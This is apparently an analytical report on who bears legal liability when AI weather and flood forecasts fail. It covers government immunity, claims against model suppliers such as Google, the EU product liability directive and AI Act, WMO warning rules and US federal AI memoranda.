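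Victims have the clearest way past government immunity when an agency breaks its own binding rules. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a claim that a federal agency had licensed a polio vaccine without first receiving test data that its regulations required. The Court held that the discretionary function exception could not protect this, because the agency had no choice about whether to demand the data. Similarly, if a binding rule requires staff to test every new model version on 20 past floods before using it, the exception would not cover a manager who skips the test.

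A rule that staff "should normally" run the test leaves them a choice, so the exception probably applies. The National Weather Service's rules on change notices allow exceptions for critical operational needs, so someone harmed by the unannounced AIGFS upgrade in July 2026 would struggle to show that the agency had broken a firm rule. Courts also disagree about whether an internal manual can bind an agency.

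**Sending or withholding a warning automatically.** Suppose an agency's software issues flood warnings automatically, and one night it treats a missing forecast as zero rainfall and sends no warning. Because no one looked at the forecast, no one decided that night whether to warn.

The government would argue that the relevant choice was the earlier decision to automate. It could cite *Varig Airlines* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that the aviation authority was immune when it chose to inspect aircraft designs by spot check and missed a defect. Having forecasters check only some warnings looks like a similar way to save staff time. Victims would answer that they were challenging a programming error, not the decision to automate, and that such an error involves no more policy than a loose wire in a lighthouse. The victims' argument seems better, but it is untested. The government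 could also reply that, after *Gaubert*, a court asks whether a decision could have involved policy, not whether anyone actually considered policy.

Victims who get past immunity must still prove that the agency was negligent and that a proper warning would have saved them. In the few forecast cases that got that far, courts did not treat a wrong forecast alone as evidence of negligence. One of Standler's examples of what might count is using untested software that contains serious errors. Official standards for testing AI models could make such a claim easier to prove. To show causation, the fishermen's families had a captain who said he would have turned back, but a family that lost someone in a flood at night may have no such witness.

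### The case for immunity, and against it

Aldrich worried mainly about the cost to the treasury. Forecasts often go wrong, and if only a few victims in each case found a persuasive expert, that cost would be "both unlimited and intolerable". Liability could also make agencies cut back their services. In 1985 an appeals court in New York had ordered the Coast Guard to pay $382,000 because it had marked a sunken hazard with too few buoys. Aldrich asked whether an official who could afford only one buoy would now place none.

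Some evidence suggests that forecasters do say less when they face legal risk. Stanley Changnon of the Illinois State Water Survey told Klein that state lawyers had advised his agency to "stay away" from weather predictions because of the liability risk. In Italy, the president of the major risks commission resigned after the 2012 verdict. These are only two examples, and the Italian experts faced prison rather than a claim for damages.

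Liability could also lead an agency to warn too often. Suppose it costs $50,000 to evacuate a district, and an evacuation prevents $200,000 of losses if a flood comes. The agency should evacuate, by the cost-loss rule, when the chance of a flood exceeds 25%. If it also expected to pay $800,000 in damages for every missed flood, it would weigh $50,000 against $1 million and evacuate whenever the chance exceeded 5%. No flood would follow 19 of every 20 evacuations ordered at a 5% chance, and people would soon stop leaving when told to.

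This example assumes that the agency pays for every miss. Under an ordinary negligence rule, it would pay only if it had been careless, so a careful agency would have little reason to lower its threshold. But courts judge with hindsight. Tauro had to choose between two qualified meteorologists who disagreed about the storm, and Aldrich, who read the same record, doubted that it had been unreasonable to leave the buoy unrepaired.

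The case against immunity is that victims bear the losses caused by someone else's carelessness. The commercial contract makes this worse, because if an agency is immune and Google's terms cap what the agency can recover at $500, neither has a financial reason to look for faults. Immunity is easiest to defend for decisions about budgets and models, where a judge would have to invent a standard. It is much harder to defend when an agency has broken its own safety rule or left a programming error in place, because a court can recognise those failures without deciding how good a forecast ought to be. But liability for broken rules also gives agencies a reason to write vague rules or none.

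### Accountability outside the courts

A court decides whether someone broke the law or owes damages, not whether they did their job well. Mazón resigned in November 2025 because of public anger about how he had spent the day of the flood. Four months later, the High Court refused to investigate him. He was still a member of the regional parliament in October 2026 (Marco, 2026, *Dos años después de la dana, la jueza acorrala a la Generalitat*).

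Parliamentary inquiries can also examine more than a court can. The Spanish parliament's inquiry into the floods questioned the mayor of Valencia and the head of national civil protection on 15 June 2026, and its mandate includes proposing improvements, according to the Congreso de los Diputados (2026). An inquiry into a failed AI forecast could ask why the agency chose the model, who tested it and whether anyone had planned for its failure. Under *Brown*, an American court would not consider most of those questions.

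The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, could examine whether the National Weather Service tests each new model version and has a working fallback before anyone is hurt. It could not compensate anyone, and it might struggle to get a supplier's logs. When Congressman Robert Garcia's office investigated the false alert in Los Angeles, it had to rely on Genasys's own explanation of the fault.

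Elections are a less precise way to hold a government responsible. Voters can remove a regional president after a disaster, but they rarely choose a government for how it buys forecast models, and they cannot vote out the supplier. Jamaica's weather service uses forecasts from the US National Hurricane Center, but people in Jamaica have no vote in the United States.

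## When the supplier of the model is liable

Sovereign immunity protects governments but not the companies that supply their forecast models. A flood victim who cannot sue the agency might therefore sue Google, and the agency might sue Google too. No court appears to have ruled on such a claim. Most would probably fail in the United States, where courts have been reluctant to hold private forecasters liable to people who never dealt with them. The European Union is about to apply a stricter product liability law to software, but that law may not cover forecasts. *Forecasting Power* (Norchi and Lynch, 2025) notes that the liability rules for private forecast providers vary between countries, so the same bad forecast could lead to compensation in one country and none in another.

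### Breach of contract

A customer who sues for breach of contract must show that the supplier broke a promise and that this caused a loss. Under Google's standard terms, a claim over an inaccurate or late forecast fails because Google promises neither accuracy nor punctual delivery.

A supplier can be liable when it breaks a specific promise. Klein and Pielke (2002) found no published American decision on an inaccurate forecast sold to a client in *Bad Weather?*. A few years later, Baum's *Legal Implications of Forecasting* reported a case in which a court held a company liable under contract law because it had not provided the forecasts and warnings specified in its agreement with a customer. A missing warning is much easier to prove than an inaccurate one. If a supplier promises an alert whenever its model predicts winds above 50 knots, the customer needs only the model's output and the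 message log to prove a breach. A promise of "accurate" forecasts is harder to enforce because the two sides will argue about what "accurate" means.

The supplier's next defence is the clause that limits its liability. American courts generally let companies limit their liability for ordinary negligence, according to Klein and Pielke. The courts are often hostile to such clauses when the harm was reckless or intentional, or when one side had much more bargaining power. Some courts accept a cap but not a complete exclusion, and those courts would apply Google's USD 500 cap. California law, which governs Google's terms, also voids clauses that exempt a company from responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. An agency might therefore escape the cap if Google had knowingly concealed that its model was broken, but probably not if a programmer had made an ordinary mistake.

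Residents who lost their homes cannot use this route, because Google's terms give them no rights.

### Negligence towards people who never dealt with the company

Someone who has no contract with the supplier must prove that the supplier owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a competent forecaster and so caused their loss. Proving the duty is the main obstacle in the United States. In June 1997 Charles Cobb went boating in Florida after watching The Weather Channel, which had predicted no bad weather. A storm threw him from the boat and he drowned. His estate sued for $10 million in *Brandt v. The Weather Channel*, and the court dismissed the case. It reasoned that broadcasters owe no duty to the general public, and that they could otherwise be liable even to builders who had poured concrete because the forecast was dry.

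Google would rely on *Brandt* to defend the Flood Hub website. The comparison is weaker for phone alerts, which Google sends to people in the area where it expects a flood. Courts have also found a duty where people had no other source of information. Baum describes *Gill v. United States*, in which a court held that air traffic controllers had to give pilots accurate and complete weather information, partly because the pilots could not get it themselves. A family on a river without gauges is in a similar position, although the family is free to ignore Google's alert, whereas pilots must follow a controller's directions.

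A claimant could add that Google chose to start sending alerts. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in *Chanon v. United States* (1972), held that the Weather Service had to take due care because it had been issuing forecasts and warnings for many years. But *Gill* and *Chanon* both concerned the government, so *Brandt* remains the closer precedent for a company. If victims relied on a bad official warning, Google can also argue that the agency made its own decision. That argument is less convincing if the agency had no other model or issued its warnings automatically.

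The second obstacle is the standard of care. A wrong forecast is not negligent in itself. Courts would probably ask whether the forecaster used methods that others in the profession accept, but there is little settled practice for AI models. Klein's examples of what might count as negligence include continuing to use instruments known to be defective and failing to warn of known hazards. A claimant could also point to ECMWF, which ran several AI models from both its old and new analyses before the May 2026 upgrade. If Google did not do the same for WeatherNext 2, the claimant could argue that a careful supplier would have. Google would answer that it had warned users of a possible loss of accuracy, which is a good defence against a claim by an agency but a weaker one against a claim by a resident who never saw the warning.

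### Misrepresentation

To prove misrepresentation, a claimant must show that the supplier made a statement it knew or should have known was false, and that the claimant reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The forecast itself is usually a weak basis for such a claim, because generally only statements about past or present facts count as fraud. An honest prediction with a reasonable basis is not fraudulent just because it turns out to be wrong. There are exceptions, such as when the forecaster knows the prediction is false.

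Klein and Pielke describe a case in which traders in frozen orange juice accused Freese-Notis, a private forecasting firm, of issuing false forecasts of cold weather to manipulate the market. The court found that the claim made no economic sense, because a firm that sells forecasts loses customers by getting them wrong.

An agency suing the supplier would have a stronger case over statements about the model than over its forecasts. Google's statement that WeatherNext 3 is "not affected" by ECMWF's upgrade is a claim about the present. If Google's own tests had shown otherwise, an agency that switched to WeatherNext 3 because of that statement would have an arguable case. Google would reply that its terms describe the data as not validated for real-world use, so no professional forecaster should have relied on the statement. The description "flagship operational model" is probably too vague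 to be false.

### Product liability in the United States

Under product liability, a victim must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but does not always have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. American courts have generally not treated the ideas in a book as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia lost their case against its publisher.

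The same appeals court had earlier treated flight charts as products. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), it upheld the liability of the chart maker Jeppesen for a crash in Alaska, even though the error was in the government landing procedure that the chart depicted. In the mushroom case, the court compared such charts to a compass and suggested that software might also be a product.

A digital rainfall map is a technical tool from which the user reads a value, so it is more like a flight chart than an encyclopedia. *Brocklesby* would also make it harder for Google to blame an error in ECMWF's analysis. Google would answer that a forecast differs from a chart because it shows what may happen rather than what exists. No American court seems to have decided between these arguments.

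### The EU's new directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product in the EU, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet. Free software counts if a company supplies it as part of its business. A victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or the law requires.

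Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. In the earlier example of a flood that cost USD 10 million, a family could claim for its house, but the agency could not claim for its pumping stations. An insurer that had paid the family could take over its claim, and insurers may be more willing than flooded households to sue a large company.

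The directive covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, one day earlier than the original text said (Official Journal of the European Union, *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2026). Google released WeatherNext 3 in August, so the 1985 directive will probably still apply to the model until Google replaces or substantially modifies it. For most software, an update is a substantial modification if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment had not foreseen and creates or increases a risk. Google and a victim could easily disagree about whether retraining the model on another year of data meets that test.

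EU countries have to put the directive into national law by the same date, and many will be late. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to a law firm's overview (Reed Smith, 2026, *EU Product Liability Directive*). Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain, had made no known progress. Slovakia has since finished, but Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania still had only drafts in November (Wolf Theiss, 2026, *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*). The German parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week, according to a press release (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The German rules start on 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

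If a country misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a company. The old national law still applies, but courts must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

The EU had also planned an AI Liability Directive but withdrew the proposal in early 2025. Members of the European Parliament now disagree about whether to bring such rules back, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. For now, negligence claims against AI suppliers depend on each country's law.

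### Is a forecast software or information?

The directive does not treat information as a product, so it does not cover the content of digital files such as e-books. The leading case is *Krone* (C-65/20), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2021 under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and the paper was only the medium that carried it.

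A file of rainfall amounts looks much like the horseradish column, because a forecaster downloads it, reads the numbers and acts on them. The claimant's best reply is that an AI model produces its error when it runs, whereas no software caused the newspaper's mistake. The European Parliament and Council describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". On that argument, WeatherNext is the defective product and the file is evidence of the defect.

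A forecast could also count as a "related service", meaning a digital service without which a product cannot perform one of its functions. The directive treats such a service as a component if the product's manufacturer controls or authorises its use. Its examples include the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. Traffic data are also information, and a flood forecast that feeds a warning app seems very similar.

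| How the forecast reaches the user | Closest category | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| File that a forecaster downloads | Information | Does an error in running the model make the model the product? |
| Model that an agency runs on Google's cloud | Software | Did the software cause the residents' losses? |
| Live feed in a warning app | Related service | Is a public agency's free app a commercial product? |
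| Google's own alert on a phone | Software or related service | Is the content of the alert only information? |
| Open weights | Software, but possibly exempt | Did Google release them as part of its business? |

Under *Krone*, Google has a strong defence for downloaded files, but its position is weaker for the live feed and the phone alert, where the forecast is built into something people use to stay safe. A court must also consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. This helps a claimant answer the objection that the river, not the software, caused the damage. An app that only warns of floods fits the description well, but a general weather model fits it less well because people also use it for purposes unrelated to safety.

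### Disclaimers and open models

If the directive applies, Google's liability cap and exclusions have no effect against an injured person, and national law cannot cap liability either. A supplier also cannot make a defective product safe by attaching a warning. Google's terms describe the data as "not intended for consumer use", but a court would also consider how people could foreseeably use them, and Google recommends WeatherNext to people who now work with public forecasts. Carelessness by the agency would not reduce the victim's claim against the supplier.

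The agency may still end up paying. Google's indemnity has an exception for losses caused by Google's own fault, but a company can be liable under the directive without fault. Google could then ask the agency to reimburse what Google paid flood victims, if the claim arose from the agency's published warning and the agency had no legal exemption. The ban on contractual limits on liability protects only the injured person, so it would not obviously prevent this.

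An open model may fall outside the directive, which exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Publishing software on an open repository does not in itself count as commercial, but charging for it does, and so does supplying it in exchange for users' personal data, except for a few uses of the data. Google charges nothing for the weights of WeatherNext 2, which supports applying the exemption. A claimant could argue that the free release promotes Google's paid cloud service, which also offers WeatherNext. It is unclear whether model weights count as open-source software if the training data are not public.

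If the exemption applies, a company that sells a flood app built on the open model is liable for the model's defects, but Google is not. If a public agency runs the model only to prepare its own warnings, there may be no commercial product, and so nobody to sue under the directive. Open weights give the agency more control but can leave flood victims with fewer companies to claim from.

### The government contractor defence

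In the United States, a company that supplies the federal government can sometimes share its protection. The leading case is *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). A Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father said that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

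1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that without the defence, victims could challenge the government's own design choices by suing the company that carried them out. That reasoning fits WeatherNext badly because Google chose the training data, the structure of the model and the way the training penalises errors. NOAA evaluates new versions and gives feedback, but approving a finished model is different from specifying its design. The Court gave the example of a standard helicopter that the government orders by model number. If its hatch happens to open outwards, the government has no particular interest in that feature, and the defence does not apply.

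The defence would be more plausible if NOAA had specified the resolution, training set and treatment of extreme winds when it ordered the model, and one of those choices had caused the harm. Even then, Google would have to show that it had disclosed the weaknesses it knew about. Some courts limit the defence to military equipment. A county or a foreign weather service could not give Google this protection by writing its own specifications, because the defence exists to protect federal decisions.

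### Proving that a 20% forecast was wrong

Suppose a model gave a town a 20% chance of flooding, the agency issued no warning and the town flooded. As with Hurricane Melissa, that single outcome proves nothing about the model. Michael Smith, founder of the forecasting company WeatherData, told Klein that probabilities protect users only if there is a long enough track record to check them.

With 100 such forecasts, a claimant can test the model. The expected number of floods is 100 × 0.2 = 20, and if the forecasts are independent, the standard deviation is:

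√(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4

If 35 floods followed, that would be 15 more than the expected 20, or 3.75 standard deviations above it. A well-calibrated model would produce 35 or more floods only about once in 3,000 such sets of forecasts. This would be strong evidence that when the model forecasts a 20% chance of flooding, the true chance is closer to 35%.

Google's experts would first question whether the floods are independent. If the floods cluster in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier example about hit rates, the standard deviation rises to about 6.9. The result is then only 2.2 standard deviations from the expected number, which would happen by chance about once in 65 times.

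They would also ask how the claimant chose the river. If lawyers searched 1,000 rivers, each with 100 independent and well-calibrated forecasts of 20%, they would have about a 29% chance of finding at least one with 35 or more floods. The claimant should therefore choose the group of forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The forecasts should also come from one version of the model, though a version may be replaced before it produces 100 of them.

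The supplier holds most of these records. Under the EU directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order their disclosure, and the court can require the supplier to compile them in a form others can understand. If the supplier refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, for example because the case involves machine learning, the court presumes a defect once the claimant shows that one was likely. The supplier can rebut either presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defence.

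### Would a better forecast have changed the outcome?

A claimant who proves that the model was badly calibrated must still show that the error caused the loss. Suppose the model forecast a 20% chance and a well-calibrated model would have forecast 35%. If the agency warns at 25%, the error prevented a warning. If it warns at 50%, residents would have received no warning either way. If it warns at 10%, the forecast was already high enough to trigger a warning, and the agency is at fault for not issuing one. A written trigger therefore gives victims much better evidence. If the agency relies on a forecaster's judgment instead, Google can always argue that the forecaster might have ignored the higher figure.

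The warning also has to reach people and give them time to act. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a better forecast would have led to a warning, an 80% chance that the family would then have received it, and a 60% chance that, having received it, they would have escaped. The chance that a better forecast would have saved them is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 34%. American courts usually require more than 50%, so the family would lose, even though each step was more likely than not. Judges and juries rarely do this multiplication, and a court that considered each step separately might decide for the family.

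The EU directive also makes causation easier to prove. Once a claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such a defect typically causes damage of that kind. Drowning in a flood that came without warning seems to be the kind of damage a defective flood alarm typically causes. Google could still rebut the presumption, for instance with evidence that the only road out was already under water by the time a better forecast would have arrived.

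## Which standards and rules apply

Negligence is easier to prove when a rule sets out what a careful forecaster or supplier should have done, but few such rules exist for commercial AI forecast models. As of December 2026, no international, EU or US federal rule appears to require a company to test its weather model before an agency uses it for public warnings. Most of the existing rules bind governments, and the EU law that binds companies probably does not cover public warnings.

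### One official voice for warnings

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) is the UN agency through which national weather services agree on common practices. One of its main principles is that each country should have a single official voice for warnings. If two sources give different advice during a flood, people may lose time deciding which to believe.

WMO's *Technical Regulations* (2023) covered warnings mainly in a short part of the chapter on public weather services. In October 2025 the World Meteorological Congress, the assembly of member states, added a section on early warning services. In the session papers, WMO (2025) described the aim as setting minimum requirements for members to act as "the single official and authoritative voice" without unnecessary conflict with their own laws. Saulo (2026) reports in *Endorsement of Early Warning Services Technical Regulations by the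 World Meteorological Congress* that the new section is now available in WMO's official languages.

WMO (2026) explained in a letter of 3 August that, under the new section, members must establish early warning services and designate one or more official providers with clearly defined responsibilities. Several agencies can therefore share the single voice. A country could, for example, designate its weather service for storms and its water agency for floods, as long as each knows its role. WMO also keeps a register with a unique identifier for every official provider, so that others can check whether an alert comes from a designated body.

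WMO rules bind states, but only weakly. No court enforces them, and there are no fines for breaking them. WMO separates standard practices, which members "shall" follow, from recommended practices, which they "should" follow. Under the WMO Convention, a member that finds a technical requirement impracticable can inform the Secretary-General and give its reasons.

WMO rules do not bind companies, so Google breaks none of them if it sends a flood alert that contradicts the national weather service. A country that wants to prevent this has to pass its own law. Japan's Meteorological Service Act, for example, requires private forecasters to get a permit and generally reserves warnings for the national agency. That may be why Google's terms exclude residents of Japan.

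### What WMO requires of forecasting centres

WMO has more detailed rules for the centres that supply forecasts to other countries. These centres belong to the WMO Integrated Processing and Prediction System (WIPPS), a network with three levels. Every member has a national centre that prepares its forecasts and warnings. Designated centres take on a particular task for others, such as forecasting tropical cyclones. World centres produce global forecasts, global ensembles and seasonal predictions.

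In its manual for the network, updated in 2024, WMO (2023) sets these main duties for world and designated centres:

- They must verify their forecasts by objective methods. For global weather models, they calculate a standard set of scores and send them to a lead centre, which publishes results from different centres in a consistent form.
- They must keep an archive and be able to rerun their past operational forecasts.
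- They must publish a technical description of their system and guidance on its strengths and limitations, and update both after every significant change.
- They must report any failure to meet the minimum specifications to the WMO Secretariat. If the matter reaches Congress or the Executive Council, that body must reconsider the centre's designation.

A warning authority that uses WeatherNext would benefit from most of these duties, but Google does not owe them. Only a member state's representative, or in some cases the president of a regional association, can nominate a centre, and WMO's Congress or Executive Council decides whether to designate it. WMO's data policy also requires designated centres to share certain "core" products free and without restrictions, whereas Google's terms exclude users in several countries.

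The manual has gaps even for public centres. It requires new documentation after a significant change but no minimum notice beforehand, so the eight months' notice ECMWF gave in 2025–26 went well beyond the requirements. Its list of activities includes flash floods and river outlooks for the coming weeks and months, but not daily forecasts of river floods, which are Flood Hub's main product. Its appendix on verification contains recommendations for flash floods, but standardised methods for cyclone and weather forecasts.

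The National Hurricane Center is a designated centre for tropical cyclones. Its duties cover the forecasts it provides to others, but do not extend to every model its forecasters consult. The Center scores Google's model even though these duties do not require it to.

### WMO's decisions on AI

WMO's Congress also passed two resolutions on AI in October 2025. *Cg-Ext(2025) resolutions* (2025) lists one on a new WIPPS strategy that incorporates AI and one calling on all stakeholders to collaborate on AI for monitoring and prediction. Neither resolution's title mentions a test that a model must pass.

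The resolutions do express caution. Congress recognised that AI systems still face considerable challenges with local high-impact weather and hydrology, and that developers must address these before operational use (WMO, *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings*, 2025). Under the published call, AI must complement existing forecasting methods and not replace them (WMO, 2025). That wording would support an agency that wants to keep its physics-based model, but it doesn't forbid an agency with little money from relying on AI alone.

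Detailed guidance has taken longer. In June 2025, WMO's Executive Council adopted a plan to develop technical guidelines for using AI in the network, and set up an advisory group that includes experts from companies (WMO, 2025). That October, more than 200 experts met in Canada to discuss how to evaluate AI forecasts before operational use, according to WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025). WMO's *Artificial intelligence*, a web page updated in 2026, calls rigorous verification "essential before AI products can be used operationally", but describes WMO's expert bodies as still developing ways to compare AI and physics-based models.

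*Outcomes of the eightieth session of the WMO Executive Council (EC-80)* (Saulo, 2026) records no separate decision on AI at the June 2026 session. The next step fell to the infrastructure commission, which had the AI strategy and amendments to the manual on its agenda (WMO, 2026). Its meeting was scheduled for 23–27 November 2026. The commission can only recommend changes to the manual's specifications, and the Executive Council or Congress decides on them. Those bodies next meet in March and June 2027, respectively, so new binding duties are unlikely before then.

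Companies, which WMO calls "non-traditional sources", may gain a formal role in the network before they have formal duties. *Empowering WMO Members to leverage AI* (Bouchet, Stav and Honda, 2025) describes a WMO pilot study on global river flood forecasts with 14 member states, in which Google is one of the modelling centres, alongside NASA and the European flood service. The study is meant to suggest common formats, verification methods and requirements for bringing such forecasts into the network. This is WMO's best opportunity to set conditions, because it could require companies to accept the archive, verification and documentation duties in return for recognition.

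### Is a flood model "high-risk" under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act of 2024 binds companies directly, including those outside the EU if people use their systems' output inside it. Its definition of an AI system covers software that infers predictions from data, so WeatherNext probably qualifies. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude physics-based models that use machine learning only to speed up part of the calculation, such as the treatment of clouds, but WeatherNext replaces the whole physics calculation.

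The Act has special rules for general-purpose models, but the Commission's criteria concern models that generate language, images or video. For a weather model, most of the important duties apply only if the system is "high-risk". Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count, and two of them come close to floods and storms:

- **Critical infrastructure.** This entry covers safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
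- **Emergency services.** This entry covers systems that evaluate emergency calls, or that dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid or decide which calls they answer first.

Neither weather forecasts nor public warnings are on the list, so the strict rules can apply to one use of a forecast but not to another.

| Use of the forecast | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A forecaster consults it before writing a flood warning | No | Public warnings are not listed |
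| An app sends flood alerts automatically | No | Automation alone does not make a use high-risk |
| Software ranks villages for rescue boats | Yes | It sets priorities for emergency services |
| Software closes an underpass before it floods | Possibly | It may be a safety component in road traffic |
| Software opens the gates of a drinking-water reservoir | Possibly | It may be a safety component in water supply |
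| Software closes a barrier that only protects against floods | No | Flood protection is not listed |

A supplier can also argue that a listed use is exempt because the system does only preparatory work and does not materially influence the decision. That argument would be hard to defend for the rescue boats if dispatchers normally follow its ranking.

These distinctions make sense for the sectors lawmakers had in mind, but in disasters they oddly place stricter rules on a program that decides which of two villages gets a boat first than on a model behind a warning to a million people. The Commission can add uses to Annex III only within the areas already listed. One of these is access to essential public services, which could arguably include warnings.

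Classification also depends on the provider's intended purpose, and the provider's advertising counts as evidence of that purpose. Google promotes WeatherNext for forecasting, not for dispatching rescue crews. An agency that uses it to dispatch crews may therefore be the one that creates the high-risk system.

### When an agency becomes the provider

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A company can be a provider even if it charges nothing.

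The provider of a high-risk system has most of the duties. It must manage risks, document the design and training data, test accuracy and robustness, and build in logging and human oversight. Before the system goes into service, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which for these uses is an internal check. Afterwards it must monitor the system and report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died.

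Such a deadline would have been useful after Google's earthquake alerts failed in Türkiye in 2023, but the Act would not have covered that failure. Türkiye is outside the EU, the system used conventional software, and the Act does not list public warnings.

The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer sees a serious risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider. A public body must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first use, unless the system falls under the critical infrastructure entry.

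An agency takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an agency might download the open WeatherNext 2 model and fine-tune it on national rainfall data. If forecasters use the fine-tuned model only to prepare public warnings, the Act adds little, because that use is not high-risk. But if the agency connects the model to software that ranks villages for rescue boats, it has changed the model's purpose and becomes the provider.

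The agency would then have to document a model whose original training it never saw. In general, the original provider must cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Google might point to its standard attribution notice, in which it calls the data unfit for real-world use. The agency could answer that this doesn't forbid high-risk use, and that Google lists operational forecasting among the permitted uses of the open model. Under the Act, suppliers of free, open-source components also don't have to sign a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system. An agency that chooses open weights may therefore be less entitled to Google's help.

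None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

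Aviation has much stricter rules. *Specific Requirements for Providers of Meteorological Services (Part-MET)*, part of a 2017 EU regulation, requires providers of aviation weather services to supply information to pilots, air traffic controllers and accident investigators, among others. The wider regulation also requires providers to obtain a certificate and notify their regulator of planned changes to their technical systems. Lawmakers could adapt this approach to flood warnings, although aviation has far fewer users and a regulator that already supervises them.

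### US federal rules on using and buying AI

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued two memoranda on AI. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Both bind agencies, so they affect a supplier only through its dealings with the government.

M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety, including public safety and critical infrastructure. The memorandum presumes that safety-critical functions of dams and emergency services are high-impact. Its scope is broader than the EU's list, because a public warning clearly affects safety.

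It is unclear when a model counts as a "principal basis" for a warning. Papin overruled Google's model on Hurricane Melissa's intensity, so the Hurricane Center could reasonably say that no single model was a principal basis for that forecast. An office that copied the model's storm track straight into its warning could not make that argument. As forecasters come to trust a model more, it can gradually become the principal basis for their warnings, perhaps unnoticed, without anyone installing new software or reviewing its classification.

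NOAA has to decide whether its uses of Google's model and its own AIGFS model are high-impact. Federal agencies publish annual inventories of their AI uses and identify which ones they consider high-impact, so NOAA's classifications belong in the Commerce Department's inventory. Each entry should show whether the classification covers only the model or also the warnings that forecasters base on it.

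An agency using high-impact AI must test it before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. It must also give people affected by a decision access to human review or an appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place, and must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply. A department's chief AI officer can grant a written waiver, for example if a requirement would seriously obstruct critical operations. Limited pilots can also be exempt, and that exemption might have covered the Hurricane Center's experimental use of Google's model in 2025.

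An agency that cannot see a supplier's code or data may test the system by sending it queries and examining the results. This works for a chatbot but less well for a forecast feed, because the agency does not choose the input and can only compare each forecast with the weather that follows. The right of appeal is also of little use to a family whose house flooded without a warning.

The memorandum could still matter in court. Under *Berkovitz*, the government loses its discretionary immunity when an agency breaks a specific binding rule. If NOAA had classified a model as high-impact and then skipped the required testing, flood victims could argue that it had no discretion to do so. The government's best reply is probably that the memorandum leaves the agency to decide what counts as enough testing. It would also argue that the memorandum is internal policy and allows waivers.

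M-25-22 is more useful for controlling a supplier. It directs agencies to avoid vendor lock-in and to write monitoring into their contracts. It also calls for terms that require vendors to notify the agency before adding new AI features or components. An agency could word these terms to cover retrained versions of a forecast model as well.

M-25-22 covers purchases, but NOAA receives Google's cyclone forecasts under a cooperative research and development agreement, which US law treats as separate from a procurement contract. The memorandum therefore probably doesn't apply to the most prominent use of a commercial AI model in American warnings, though NOAA could still choose to ask for the same terms. Neither memorandum covers counties, states or foreign weather services.

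### Standards for alerts and management

The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) is a standard format for warning messages. It lets an agency write an alert once and send it through phones, radio and websites. Each message has an identifier and fields for the area, urgency, severity and certainty of the danger. The agency can update or cancel the alert by referring to that identifier. WMO's Congress endorsed CAP as a recommended practice, according to WMO (2024), so member states are not strictly bound to use it.

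CAP can also help separate official roles. In an example from WMO's *Communicating for Life-saving Action*, a scientific agency describes the hazard and tells people to follow local media. The civil authority then reuses that description and adds evacuation routes.

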